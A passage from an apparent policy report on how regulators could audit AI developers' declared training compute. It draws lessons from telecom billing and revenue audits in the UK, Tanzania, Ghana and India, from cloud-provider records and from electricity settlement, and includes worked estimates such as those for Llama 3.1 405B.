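Commsrisk's editor, Eric Priezkalns, a former telecoms risk director, argues that neither BABT nor Ofcom had any independent data to test O2's account against. In his view, BABT passed messages between O2 and Ofcom. BABT reported that O2 had resolved the problem on 7 March 2019, but double charges continued for another eight days. Ofcom asked O2 to analyse a small sample of refunded accounts, but let O2 pick them. In Commsrisk's *Can Regulatory Billing Audits Cope with Change?*, Priezkalns adds that most countries don't require such audits and have no more complaints about bills than those that do.

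Ofcom made its case for the scheme before the O2 error came to light. In its 2013 consultation it judged that the direction was generally working well, and most respondents supported keeping it compulsory for household voice services. Ofcom argued that approval bodies gave customers reassurance they could not get by checking their own bills. In the O2 decision, it accepted that billing errors will sometimes occur and blamed O2's managers for failing to prevent, find and correct this one.

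The critics are right that approval gave customers little protection in this case. O2 measured the calls correctly and made the error later, when it combined bills with payments, so an independent record of calls would not have helped. An auditor could have found the error by choosing a few dozen former customers and recalculating what each owed from their complete account history. The comparison with other countries is also weak evidence, because complaints can miss widespread errors. When O2 searched the records of 4,000 affected customers, it identified one complaint about the double charge.

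An auditor of training compute also has to check the records, because an independent electricity reading cannot show whether the developer wrongly classified work as exempt.

### Tracing a declared total

For a training run, the audit would start with a worksheet that divides the declared total into stages, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers provide a formula for each stage and link it to the supporting documents. The auditor could then compare several records that the developer creates for ordinary engineering and accounting purposes:

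| Record | What it shows | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log, from the software that assigns jobs to chips | Which chips each job used, and for how long | Invoices or chip purchases |
| Step log | How many tokens the model processed at each step | Dataset size and number of repeats |
| Checkpoints, the saved copies of a model during training | The number of parameters and the progress made | Times and totals in the step log |
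| Failure records | When jobs stopped and which steps they repeated | Gaps and restarts in the scheduler log |
| Invoices | How many chip-hours the developer bought | Total hours in the scheduler log |

Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The step log shows a million steps of 15 million tokens each, and the developer saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. The short formula gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP for the work between two checkpoints. On 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, that work should take a little over three hours.

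If the scheduler log shows six hours instead, either utilisation was only about 20% or the chips did work that is missing from the step log. The auditor can ask the developer to load the earlier checkpoint and repeat 100 steps on the same number of chips, which would take less than four minutes at 40% utilisation. If the test takes about seven minutes, low utilisation explains the six hours. If it takes four, the developer has to explain the extra hours.

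This test would find errors within a declared job. To find jobs that the developer left out, the auditor has to start from the scheduler log and check whether each large job appears in the worksheet. Suppose the auditor selects 20 chip-hours at random and looks up the jobs they belong to. If omitted jobs account for 20% of all chip-hours, the auditor has a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If they account for only 1%, the chance is 18%. A small sample can therefore expose a large omission, provided that the auditor chooses the sample and the log is complete. Invoices and cloud providers' records can help to establish that it is complete.

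The auditor must also check how the developer classified each job. Under the Commission's rules, for example, failed experiments do not count. Logs normally record which checkpoint a job started from, so the auditor can trace the released model back through earlier checkpoints to the first training step. If a supposedly failed experiment produced a checkpoint that the main run later used, its compute should probably count. The auditor cannot trace synthetic data through the model's parameters in this way, and has to find the files in the training dataset and identify the inference jobs that produced them, along with any samples the developer discarded.

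Failure records also limit how much of a discrepancy a developer can blame on broken chips. When a chip breaks, the developer usually returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps, so the chips do more work than the final token count implies. During the training of Meta's Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures reduced utilisation by only 1%. A developer that blames failures for a 30% discrepancy should be able to show far more lost time than that.

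The amount of data is a practical problem. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and Erben and colleagues think it would be unwieldy for developers to submit a log for every chip. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the number of chips, utilisation and running time. Averages would be enough for a first calculation, but an auditor cannot trace them back to individual jobs. Developers could submit the averages and keep the detailed logs for the auditor to sample.

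Developers would also need to keep their job logs long enough for an auditor to check them. By the time Ofcom investigated, O2 had deleted its complaints data from before 2012, and the only document it could produce about its first discovery of the error was a request to change the software. A form stating a model's total compute is similarly limited if the developer has deleted the job logs behind it. The developer should also record changes to the number format, the number of chips or the software that counts FLOP. The auditor can then test the periods before and after each change, because a repair like O2's might have introduced a new error.

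Finally, the auditor should obtain records from the people who made them. Ofcom discovered O2's other errors by comparing the company's summary with its contractor's emails. In an AI company, the finance department, the cluster's operators and the training team each have reasons to keep accurate records. Falsifying all these records consistently would be harder than changing one worksheet, though a determined company could still do it.

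### Two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough information about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to make both kinds of estimate. Its 2024 paper gives 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens. The architecture-based formula gives

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model card, a fact sheet that Meta released with the model, gives 30.84 million hours of H100 time. With a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, the hardware-based formula gives

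3.084 × 10^7 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware-based estimate is about 16% higher than the short formula's result and 8% higher than the detailed total of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes attention.

Utilisation could explain much of the rest. Meta's paper reports values from 38% to 43%, depending on cluster size and text length. At 38%, the hardware-based estimate falls to 4.2 × 10^25, about 3% above the detailed calculation. Time lost to failures might account for another percentage point. The model card does not divide the hours by stage, so they may also include work other than pre-training. An auditor with access to the scheduler log could settle this by adding up the hours for each job.

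The number of chip-hours is plausible. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, which would take 78 days to accumulate 30.84 million chip-hours. That is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of a modern training run.

Both estimates put the model far above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the chip-hours alone would show this. Even at 20% utilisation, the bottom of the typical range, they imply 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To claim a total below the threshold, Meta would have had to show that utilisation was under about 9% or that most of the hours went to other work.

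### How large a gap should prompt an audit

The estimates for Llama agree unusually well. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 in a comparison of 23 models.

The tenfold gap that they treat as implausible is therefore a very loose trigger for an audit. Suppose a developer used the same chip-hours as Meta but falsely reported 3.7 trillion training tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. Its architecture-based estimate would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, while its hardware-based estimate would still be 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only 4.9 times as large.

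The Commission's 30% margin implies a much lower trigger. Acceptable estimates run from 23% below the true total to 43% above it, so two of them can differ by a factor of at most 1.43/0.77, or 1.86. If the gap is larger, at least one estimate must be outside the margin. Erben and colleagues consider a factor of two normal, but that is already too large for both estimates to be acceptable. Llama's ratio of 1.16 is well within the limit.

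A gap above 1.86 would give the regulator a good reason to ask for the inputs and trace them. It would not prove that the declaration is false, because the provider may have declared the more accurate of the two estimates. Some honest developers would be questioned, so the regulator should not treat the gap alone as a violation. The regulator should also investigate smaller gaps when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

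Erben and colleagues suggest settling the official figure by taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, A and B:

2AB / (A + B)

For Llama, the harmonic mean is 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the detailed calculation. But the harmonic mean is always less than twice the smaller estimate, so a developer can keep it low by falsifying only one. If the hardware-based estimate is 4.4 × 10^25 and the developer reports an architecture-based estimate of 5 × 10^24, the mean is 9 × 10^24. The two estimates differ by less than tenfold, and the official figure is below the European threshold. A regulator that cannot explain the difference would do better to use the higher estimate until the developer's records justify a lower one.

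Close agreement does not prove accuracy either. The developer that reported 3.7 trillion tokens could make its two estimates match by also claiming a utilisation of 8%. Comparing only the totals would not reveal this, but an auditor who checked the inputs would notice that the utilisation was implausibly low and could test it by repeating a few training steps from a checkpoint.

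## Second figures from telecom traffic monitors and cloud providers

A developer that supplies both estimates can make them agree, so a regulator would prefer to get the second from someone else. Governments have also wanted independent figures on telephone companies. In many countries, operators count their own traffic and revenue, report the totals to the state, and pay taxes and fees on them. Most regulators rely on these reports, but since the late 2000s several governments in sub-Saharan Africa have paid contractors to connect monitoring equipment to the operators' networks.

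*Assessing the impact of telecoms traffic monitoring systems in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Okeleke, 2022) is the broadest survey of these systems. It draws on answers from seven regulators and from companies representing 24 operators, but Okeleke wrote it for an interested party, the mobile operators' trade association GSMA. In some countries the contractor attaches probes to the operator's network, while in others the operator must send its traffic through a gateway that the contractor monitors.

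Governments first bought the monitors to catch hidden calls. An operator that connects a call from abroad charges the foreign company a fee, and the state often takes part of it. Fraudsters avoid the fee by carrying the call over the internet to a box of local prepaid SIM cards, which makes it look like a local call. Regulators estimated that 50% to 90% of international traffic arrived this way at the peak of the practice. These calls resemble undeclared training runs, because nobody reports them. Governments later also used the monitors to check the totals that licensed operators declared, which is closer to checking whether a declared FLOP figure is too low.

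### Tanzania's two revenue systems

Tanzania's communications regulator, TCRA, obtained its monitor in 2013 from a private supplier, which financed, built and operated it before handing it over in January 2019. TCRA (2019) lists seven modules, including traffic monitoring, fraud management and revenue assurance. Foreign companies paid at least 25 US cents a minute for calls into Tanzania. The local operator kept 13 cents, the Treasury received 7, and TCRA took 5, partly to pay for the system.

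TCRA credits the monitor with cutting illegal traffic from 70% of international calls in the early 2010s to 1% by 2018. Okeleke accepts that monitors may have helped in some countries, along with the operators' own fraud controls. But many callers also left the monitored network for services such as WhatsApp, for which the monitor had no module. Incoming international calls to Tanzania fell by 14% a year between 2010 and 2020, compared with 2% in Kenya, and Okeleke attributes part of the difference to Tanzania's higher charges.

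Checking declared revenue went less well, according to the National Audit Office of Tanzania's *Management of Revenue Collection from Telecommunication Service Providers* (2020). The tax authority could use two electronic systems, its own and TCRA's revenue module, which showed the sales of the three largest private operators from January 2018. The auditors compared eight months of figures from both systems for one of these operators, Tigo. The tax authority's system showed revenue of 732.4 billion shillings and TCRA's showed 727 billion.

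The auditors reported a discrepancy of 6.6 billion shillings, but they added up the monthly differences without regard to direction. TCRA's figure was higher in July, so the net difference is 5.4 billion, or 0.7%.

Both systems received their data from the operators instead of measuring Tigo's sales separately, and the auditors had expected them to match exactly. The 0.7% gap therefore shows how closely two copies of Tigo's data agreed, not whether the data were true. The energy figure in a European model's documentation has the same weakness if the provider derives it from the compute total.

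The tax authority found a far larger problem by auditing Tigo's tax records. For 2014 and 2015 it calculated 209 billion shillings, while Tigo had reported 0.5 billion in its value-added tax returns. The authority asked Tigo to recalculate, so the difference of 208 billion (roughly $90 million) still had to be explained and was not yet a debt. Such audits were rare. The authority could have audited six operators in each of four years, or 24 audits in all, but it planned nine and completed two.

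Okeleke found no evidence that operators misreport, and noted that Tanzanian operators' traffic data had consistently stayed within the 2% variance that TCRA allows. This is compatible with the gap at Tigo, because a company can count its calls correctly and still make a large error when it calculates the tax. O2 similarly timed calls correctly and then billed customers twice.

Tanzania's experience also shows that a second figure can exist without anyone using it. The tax authority's own system was out of service from July 2018 to June 2019, and 681 billion shillings of tax payments went unverified. The authority had too little bandwidth and storage to download large files from TCRA's system, so employees took hard disks to TCRA's office to collect the data. TCRA trained ten of them in 2018, but most of the trained IT staff later moved to other departments.

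### Ghana's Common Platform

Ghana's government signed a contract with the company KelniGVG in December 2017 to build a "Common Platform". Citi Newsroom describes the platform as connected to equipment in every mobile network and to the clearing house that handles calls between operators. It had modules for traffic, fraud, revenue and mobile money. The telecoms regulator and the tax authority were to share the results.

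Before the platform, operators declared their revenue as a single sum, and the tax authority could not separate their lines of business. According to MyJoyOnline, the communications minister said that under-declaration had cost the state 300 million cedis in taxes between 2015 and early 2017. She later put the savings at 1.5 billion cedis, or about $260 million, from February 2017 to August 2020.

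The operators challenged the minister to provide evidence, according to NorvanReports. Commsrisk's *National RA Audit Row Continues in Ghana* asked why, if operators had cheated on such a scale, she was not prosecuting them. The dates also give reason for doubt, because the government launched KelniGVG's platform in October 2018 and it cannot have metered calls made in 2015 or 2016. The first claim must rest on older records or an extrapolation, and either would have to be published before anyone could check it.

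Even a perfect count of calls would not have given the operators' revenue. Customers buy bundles and personal offers, so the average price of a minute changes constantly. An outsider who counts 10 million minutes and applies a list price of 10 cents gets $1 million, but if the average price was 6 cents, an honest operator would declare $600,000. Okeleke points out that operators track this average carefully, and that multiplying it by the minutes gives a much better estimate. But outsiders have to get the average from the operator. Hardware-based estimates have the same problem with utilisation, because outsiders can count chip-hours but usually depend on the developer to say how well it used them.

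The platform cost $1,491,225 a month, according to Commsrisk's *Ghana Spends 84% of Inbound International Traffic Revenue on GVG Assurance Contract*, or $89 million over five years. If the savings the minister claimed were real, they were about three times the cost. But her successor said the fees equalled 28% of the state's revenue from incoming international calls in 2018 and 84% in October 2024, and MyJoyOnline reports that he decided not to extend the contract.

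The 84% leaves out any extra tax on domestic services, so it is less damning than it sounds. The government had agreed to a fixed price for the metering. If the monthly fee stayed the same in dollars, the rise implies that revenue from incoming calls fell by two thirds, from about $5.3 million a month to $1.8 million.

Privacy was the other main objection. In 2018, two citizens asked a court to stop the project because KelniGVG would connect to all the physical equipment in the networks. One of them argued, in a Facebook exchange reported by Global Voices, that the platform would reach beyond the billing system and could expose the content of calls. Starr FM (2018) reported that the judge refused to stop the project because the two citizens had offered no real evidence that the platform would breach their privacy.

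Less than two years later, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government widened the platform's use. Laws.Africa's *Emergency Communications System Instrument, 2020* (2020) shows that operators had to send the platform roaming files and location logs "to facilitate location-based tracking". A subscriber sued, and in 2021 the High Court ordered the regulator to stop collecting subscribers' personal information and gave the government 14 days to delete what it held, according to Media Defence's *Arthur v Ghana Telecommunications Company (2021)*. Commsrisk reported that the judge also awarded the subscriber 20,000 cedis in damages from each of Vodafone, the regulator and the contractor. The citizens who lost in 2018 had lacked evidence, but it was reasonable for them to fear that officials would use the connection for more than revenue.

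The GSMA would prefer that public agencies instead audit operators' records with better skills and tools. The Tigo case supports this position, although operators have an interest in avoiding outside equipment.

### India's audits of declared revenue

India has relied on records alone. Its telecom operators pay the state a share of their "adjusted gross revenue", which they calculate themselves. They long argued that the national auditor had no authority to examine private companies' books. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2014, because the state was entitled to a share of the revenue and had to be able to check the figures.

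Two years later the Comptroller and Auditor General reported that six operators had understated their revenue by about 460 billion rupees between 2006 and 2010. Much of the difference came from classification. For example, operators had deducted dealer discounts before declaring revenue and left out some interest and investment gains. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled largely for the government in a long dispute over what counts as revenue, leaving the companies with enormous arrears.

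The auditors found these sums in the accounts. A probe on the network could not have found them, because a count of calls does not show a dealer's discount. Many disputes about training compute will probably resemble India's, in that both sides will agree on what the chips did but not on whether it counts as training compute.

### What cloud companies know

Cloud providers hold the nearest thing to an outside record of training compute. Many AI developers rent accelerators from providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. To send bills and keep their machines running, the providers record which customer had which chips and for how long. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries for regulators by protecting the systems they host, keeping records, verifying what their customers do, and acting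 against those that break the rules.

A cloud provider's bill has an advantage over the developer's own figure because a billing error in either direction costs one of the two companies money, which gives that company a reason to dispute it. If a developer declares 20 million chip-hours and its cloud provider billed it for 30 million, the regulator can ask for an explanation without estimating anything.

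Erben, Heim and colleagues write that a regulator would need to learn from cloud providers what type of work a customer did, to separate training from inference or scientific computing. The hardware is a simple indicator, since tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network, rented for weeks, suggest a large training run. To classify the work more precisely, the provider could examine activity across the cluster, perhaps with a machine-learning program that recognises training.

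The regulator must also know how much work the customer did. A provider can estimate this by multiplying the combined peak speed of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. It can make a more precise estimate from records of activity, such as the data that passes within and between accelerators.

Both methods give an upper bound on the compute used in a training run, because they measure everything the customer did with the chips. A developer that rents a cluster for four months may use it to train one large model, or to train several small ones, test ideas and serve users. The table shows three imaginary customers that rented H100s, used 16-bit numbers and each declared a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

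| Rental | FLOP at full peak speed | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Could the model exceed 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for 60 days | 5.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | No |
| 5,000 chips for 60 days | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Possibly |
| 20,000 chips for 120 days | 2.1 × 10^26 | 8.2 × 10^25 | Yes, several times over |

The bill is enough to clear the customer with 1,000 chips, which would have needed a utilisation of about 97% to reach the threshold, even with 8-bit numbers. For the customer with 20,000 chips, the bill shows only that it could have trained a much larger model. Cloud records are therefore most useful for clearing small developers, and would let a regulator save its auditors for the few customers that rented enough computing to reach the threshold.

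Only the figure that assumes peak speed is strictly an upper bound. A provider that assumes 40% utilisation will report too little compute if the customer achieved 50%.

More detailed records would narrow the bound but reduce the customer's privacy. Patterns of traffic between chips can reveal something about a model's design, which chip-hours reveal little about. The objection to connecting Ghana's platform to more than the billing system applies here too. A regulator could start with the bills and ask for activity records only if the bills don't settle the question.

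### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) give the most detailed recent design in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They wrote it for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, rather than to check training-compute declarations. They imagine BIS letting a foreign cloud company buy American chips on condition that it sells no more than a set number of FLOP to certain customers. BIS would then need to know how much compute each customer received.

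For each reporting period, the cloud provider would collect its records of which chips it had allocated to whom, along with bills and any readings of utilisation or power. It would then calculate each customer's compute with the hardware-based formula, add up all of the customer's jobs, and compare the total with the chip-hours billed. Twice a year it would send the totals and supporting records to BIS or to an accredited auditor. To limit the burden, the rule could cover only customers in high-risk countries who use more than a certain number of chip-hours per quarter.

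If the provider cannot measure utilisation directly, Avellar and Grunewald would let it use a default value or infer the compute from power consumption. With a default of 40%, the reported compute would be twice the true figure for a customer that achieved 20%, and a third too low for one that achieved 60%. The reported chip-hours would be more reliable than the reported FLOP, so a regulator should ask for both.

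Some features that suit export controls fit training declarations less well. The report gives one total per customer, so it does not show how much compute went into a particular model. A six-month cycle is also too slow to check a European notification, which is due within two weeks. It is fast enough for an audit after the fact, provided that the auditor adds up consecutive reports, since a run from May to August would be split between two of them.

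The scheme would also need new institutions, since no accreditation system for such auditors exists yet. In July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate cloud access to chips, although BIS could impose conditions when it licensed exports, and Congress was considering a bill to widen its powers. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective, meaning that a sophisticated actor could evade them, and concede that most of their methods depend partly on documents from the company under scrutiny. A cloud provider that wanted to keep a valuable customer could understate the rental period in its report, so an auditor would have to compare the report with the payments the provider had received.

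### Several providers and hidden customers

A developer can keep its total at each cloud provider low by renting from several. Each provider's records give an upper limit only for the work done on its own chips. Suppose five providers each report that a customer could have performed at most 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Each figure is below the European threshold, but the customer could have used up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total to train a single model, which is above it.

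Training one model in several distant data centres at the same time is difficult, because the chips must exchange large amounts of data. Training it in one data centre after another is much easier. With a common training method, a checkpoint that allows training to resume takes about 12 bytes per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 1.2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can move that in 16 minutes.

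Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud providers share information about customers, as American banks do to detect money laundering. This works only if the providers can tell that they are serving the same customer. A developer could rent from one company in its own name, from another through a subsidiary and from a third through a reseller.

Customer identification is meant to solve this problem. Erben and colleagues describe a "know your customer" scheme in which cloud providers would have to identify anyone with access to more than a set amount of compute. They might also record the customer's corporate structure, its ultimate owners and the purpose of the work. Executive Order 14110 called for a basic version that would have required American cloud providers to identify foreigners who trained highly capable models on their machines and report the training to the Commerce Department.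 President Trump revoked the order before anyone could see how well this worked.

The check depends on good ownership data. For risky chip exports, Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers collect registration numbers, shareholdings and directors' names, then search commercial databases for links to banned companies. They warn that a database with gaps will miss a well-hidden owner. Comparing a customer's line of business with its stated use of compute is an even weaker check, because a front company can claim a business that needs many chips. The task may be easier for training declarations, because developers of large models are usually well-known companies that want to sell a product in the regulator's market. They would have to hide the rental while publicising the model.

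### Developers with their own data centres

Cloud records are much less useful when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designed. Its internal accounts may record how much computing time each team used, but no independent seller has an interest in making that number high. Erben and colleagues make the same point about closely linked companies. A cloud provider that owns a large stake in a developer may care more about the developer's success than about the accuracy of one report.

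For such companies the regulator, like the Tanzanian tax authority, would have two figures from one source. It could still look for relevant records outside the company. The electricity supplier knows how much power the data centre used, and the seller of the chips, if there was one, knows how many it delivered, but neither knows which model the chips were training.

Location is another obstacle, since around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer that sells a model in the EU, but an order to a cloud provider in Texas or Malaysia might need another government's help. Erben and colleagues consider cloud reporting technically feasible, because providers already collect much of the data, but they think the legal side is harder.

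As an alternative, they suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for records and submit them as proof of compliance. This avoids the jurisdictional problem because the request comes from the customer. The scheme would probably work well for a small developer that wants to show it could not have reached 10^25 FLOP. It would do little against a dishonest developer, which could submit genuine records from one provider and say nothing about a second. The regulator would have to ask the developer for a signed list of every provider it used, so that leaving one out would be a false statement.

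### Estimates from public information

When no company will share records, outsiders can still estimate training compute from public information. Erben and colleagues mention company hardware announcements as one source. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s and reach 10^25 FLOP in 20 hours.

A fleet total is a poor basis for estimating any one model's training compute. Llama 3.1 405B trained for at least 78 days on up to 16,384 chips, and Meta put its compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A fleet of 350,000 chips could have performed 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 78 days, so an outsider who assumed that the whole fleet had trained the model would have overestimated its compute by a factor of about 24.5.

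Reports about a specific training run are much better. Suppose a newspaper learns that a company trained a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days. At 20% utilisation in 16-bit numbers, the total is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 60% in 8-bit numbers it is 1.8 × 10^26, six times as much. The whole range is above the European threshold of 10^25, but the American threshold of 10^26 lies inside it, so we can't tell whether the run crossed that one.

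Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute from its performance. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of its errors on unfamiliar text, from its training compute, and loss helps to predict its scores on standard tests. Erben and colleagues suggest reversing these steps, which requires no secret information. A regulator could use the method to spot-check models that developers declare to be well below the threshold.

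The reversal greatly magnifies errors. In the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss L falls very slowly as compute C rises:

L ∝ C^(−0.05), so C ∝ L^(−20)

If the estimate of a model's loss is 1% too low, the compute estimate derived from it is 22% too high. If the loss estimate is 5% too low, the compute estimate is 2.8 times the true value. Test scores are unlikely to reveal a model's loss to within 1%, especially if the developer trained it on similar questions.

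Better algorithms add a larger uncertainty. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose a new model performs as well as one that took 10^25 FLOP two years earlier. The new model would have needed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP if the halving time was 14 months, and about 4 × 10^23 if it was 5 months. These estimates differ by a factor of about eight, even before the auditor allows for errors in the test scores. A company with unusually good methods could have used less compute than the lower estimate.

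Distillation and reasoning training can raise test scores with little extra compute, which makes estimates of compute from those scores even less reliable. Such estimates are therefore useful mainly for choosing which declarations to examine. If a developer declares 2 × 10^23 FLOP for a model that performs like recent models trained with 10^25 FLOP, the regulator has a good reason to request the training records.

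## Balancing total supply against declared use

A regulator can check figures only for the models and customers it knows about. Electricity companies have a way to detect consumption that nobody reported. They compare the energy that enters an area with the energy that customers' meters record there:

unexplained remainder = energy entering − metered sales − expected technical losses

Technical losses are the energy that wires and transformers turn into heat. Suppose 1,000 gigawatt-hours enter a region in a year, customers' meters record 900, and engineers expect losses of 70. The other 30, or 3% of the supply, could be due to theft, faulty meters or a mistake in the expected losses, and the calculation can't show which.

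Some networks lose far more. *Jamaica PPA Transparency Snapshot* (2026), a review of power contracts by the think tank Energy for Growth Hub, puts Jamaica's losses at 26.9%, including theft and grid inefficiencies. Business groups cited by the Jamaica Observer (2025) put them at about 28%, compared with an average of 15% in Latin America and the Caribbean.

### How Great Britain settles the difference

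In Great Britain, the company Elexon runs settlement, the process that determines how much electricity each supplier must pay for in every half-hour. It divides the country into 14 regions. Many household meters record only a running total, so the system spreads each customer's use over the half-hours according to a typical pattern. It then adds expected losses, using factors that the local network companies calculate. Elexon's *GSP Group Correction Factors* describes the last step, in which the system scales the suppliers' totals to match the energy that entered the region.

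If 1,000 megawatt-hours enter a region in a half-hour and the suppliers' totals, including losses, add up to 985, multiplying those totals by a correction factor of about 1.015 makes them match the supply. This assumes the factor applies equally to all consumption. Elexon treats any factor between 0.9 and 1.1 as reasonable for a half-hour (*GSP Group Correction Factors data from the Trading Operations Report*).

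Errors in the half-hourly patterns should largely cancel out over a year, and the average factor used to be close to 1. But in its consultation *Energy price cap methodology* (2025), the energy regulator Ofgem calculated an average uplift of 1.46% for the two financial years to March 2025. Possible causes include outdated consumption patterns, missing readings, faulty meters, theft, and loss factors based on data from three years earlier.

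The supplier OVO presented regional figures at Elexon's *Issue 119 Workgroup Meeting 4* (2026). Between 2018 and 2024, total losses, including the unexplained part, rose in 12 of the 14 regions. In Yorkshire they rose from 9.8% to 13.5%, while in South Wales they fell from 6.2% to 5.6%. Electric cars and heat pumps explain some of the increase, because technical losses grow with the square of the power flowing through a wire. The workgroup did not investigate why the regions differed or how much of the increase was theft.

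Network companies estimate expected losses from past differences between energy in and energy out, without separating heat in the wires from theft. Theft that continues for several years can therefore become part of the expected losses and stop showing up as unexplained loss. A regulator of training compute would make the same mistake if it based a developer's normal overhead on the developer's own past figures, because steady hidden use would be counted as overhead.

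### Two meters wired in reverse

Elexon also compares supply and consumption in each region over a year. *Update on investigations into Settlement errors at two GSP groups* describes two serious errors that this check led Elexon to find in 2022, one in London and one in south-east England. Inspectors visited the sites and found that in each region a meter on the connection to the national transmission network was wired in reverse, so it recorded energy entering the region as energy leaving it.

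A reversed meter causes an error of twice its reading. If 1,000 gigawatt-hours enter a region and 50 of them pass through the reversed meter, the recorded total is 950 − 50, or 900 gigawatt-hours.

Elexon put the total impact at about £117.5 million. It could correct the London data in the normal settlement process, which takes 14 months. The other error was older, so a disputes committee had to approve corrections going back up to 28 months. The yearly comparison identified the regions, but only a site visit could establish the cause. Both faults were in the meters that measured supply, not in customers' meters. The equivalent for AI would be a mistake in the list of accelerators, which would make the balance wrong however carefully the auditor checked the declared jobs.

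An outside auditor checks settlement. According to Elexon's *What does a ‘Qualified’ BSC Audit Opinion mean?*, the auditor qualifies its opinion (records a reservation) unless it can give reasonable assurance that the total error in settlement is below 1.2 terawatt-hours, about 0.5% of the electricity supplied in Great Britain in a year. The auditors of the Irish electricity market also use 0.5%, but of the market's annual value, according to the market's operator, SEMO (2025). The British limit applies to settlement errors, not to the unexplained remainder, which suppliers pay for whatever its size.

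In September 2025 Elexon began charging part of the remainder to large customers whose meters already recorded their use every half-hour. The energy company Drax objected that precisely metered customers were paying for energy they had not used, and from May 2026 Ofgem reversed the change for customers still on the old settlement system (Drax's *Ofgem to amend half-hourly ‘Group Correction Factors’ from 5 May 2026* (2026)). An AI regulator could not share out unexplained compute in this way, because adding 1% to the compute declared for every model would hide an undeclared model.

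### Compute accounting

Compute accounting applies the same subtraction to accelerators. The auditor works out how much compute a cluster could have delivered and subtracts the operator's declared uses that the auditor has verified. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. The paper is about treaties between governments that might cheat, but a national regulator could do the same calculation for a company.

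The operator would keep a register of every job, and the auditor could verify a job by repeating parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust. The auditor could also leave out of the count any chips that are physically unable to take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links outside it. Such groups can run a trained model for users but exchange data too slowly to train a large model together. Better methods for training over slow links would weaken the case for leaving these chips out.

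The calculation needs a complete list of uses, including inference, experiments and idle time. The laws now in force require information from developers only about particular models, so they don't provide such a list.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips:

| Method | Total supply | Amount credited to declared work | Main assumption |
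|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed efficiency | Active chip-hours | Declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation) | The developer ran its declared work about as efficiently as possible |
| Estimated operations | Hardware FLOP, estimated from power and other readings | Declared model FLOP × an allowed ratio of hardware to model FLOP | The readings convert reliably to FLOP, and the chips repeated few operations |
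| Physical signature | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose readings match the pattern expected of the declared work | Hidden work cannot produce the same pattern |

The assumed-efficiency method needs the least equipment, because an electricity meter on each server can show when its chips were active, but choosing the utilisation is difficult. Suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. If the auditor assumes 50% utilisation, the declared work accounts for 5.6 million chip-hours. An honest developer that achieved only 40% used 6.9 million, so 1.4 million chip-hours remain unexplained even though it hid nothing. If the auditor assumes 40% and the developer achieves 50%, the developer has 1.4 million spare chip-hours, which it could use to perform another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in secret.

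Baker and colleagues would assume high utilisation, accepting more false alarms in exchange for less hidden compute. They suggest that the auditor could help honest developers reach that level.

For the estimated-operations method, the auditor converts power readings to hardware FLOP, using an uncertain figure for energy per operation. Chips may also perform more operations than the operator declares because they recompute activations. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 because of this repetition. If the auditor accepts a ratio of 1.5 between performed and declared operations, a developer with enough memory to avoid the repetition could use the other 5 × 10^24 FLOP for something else. But if the auditor accepts only a ratio of 1, the honest developer in the example cannot account for a third of its chips'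 operations. The method suits inference better, since chips normally repeat no operations when they run a finished model.

The same readings may also fit several kinds of work that take different numbers of operations. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers. Sensor readings show that the first performed either 100 FLOP of task A or 200 of task B, and the second either 200 of task A or 100 of task B. The operator could run the 200-FLOP task on each server and declare the 100-FLOP task, leaving half its work undeclared. An auditor could prevent this by rejecting declarations that assign tasks to servers so inefficiently.

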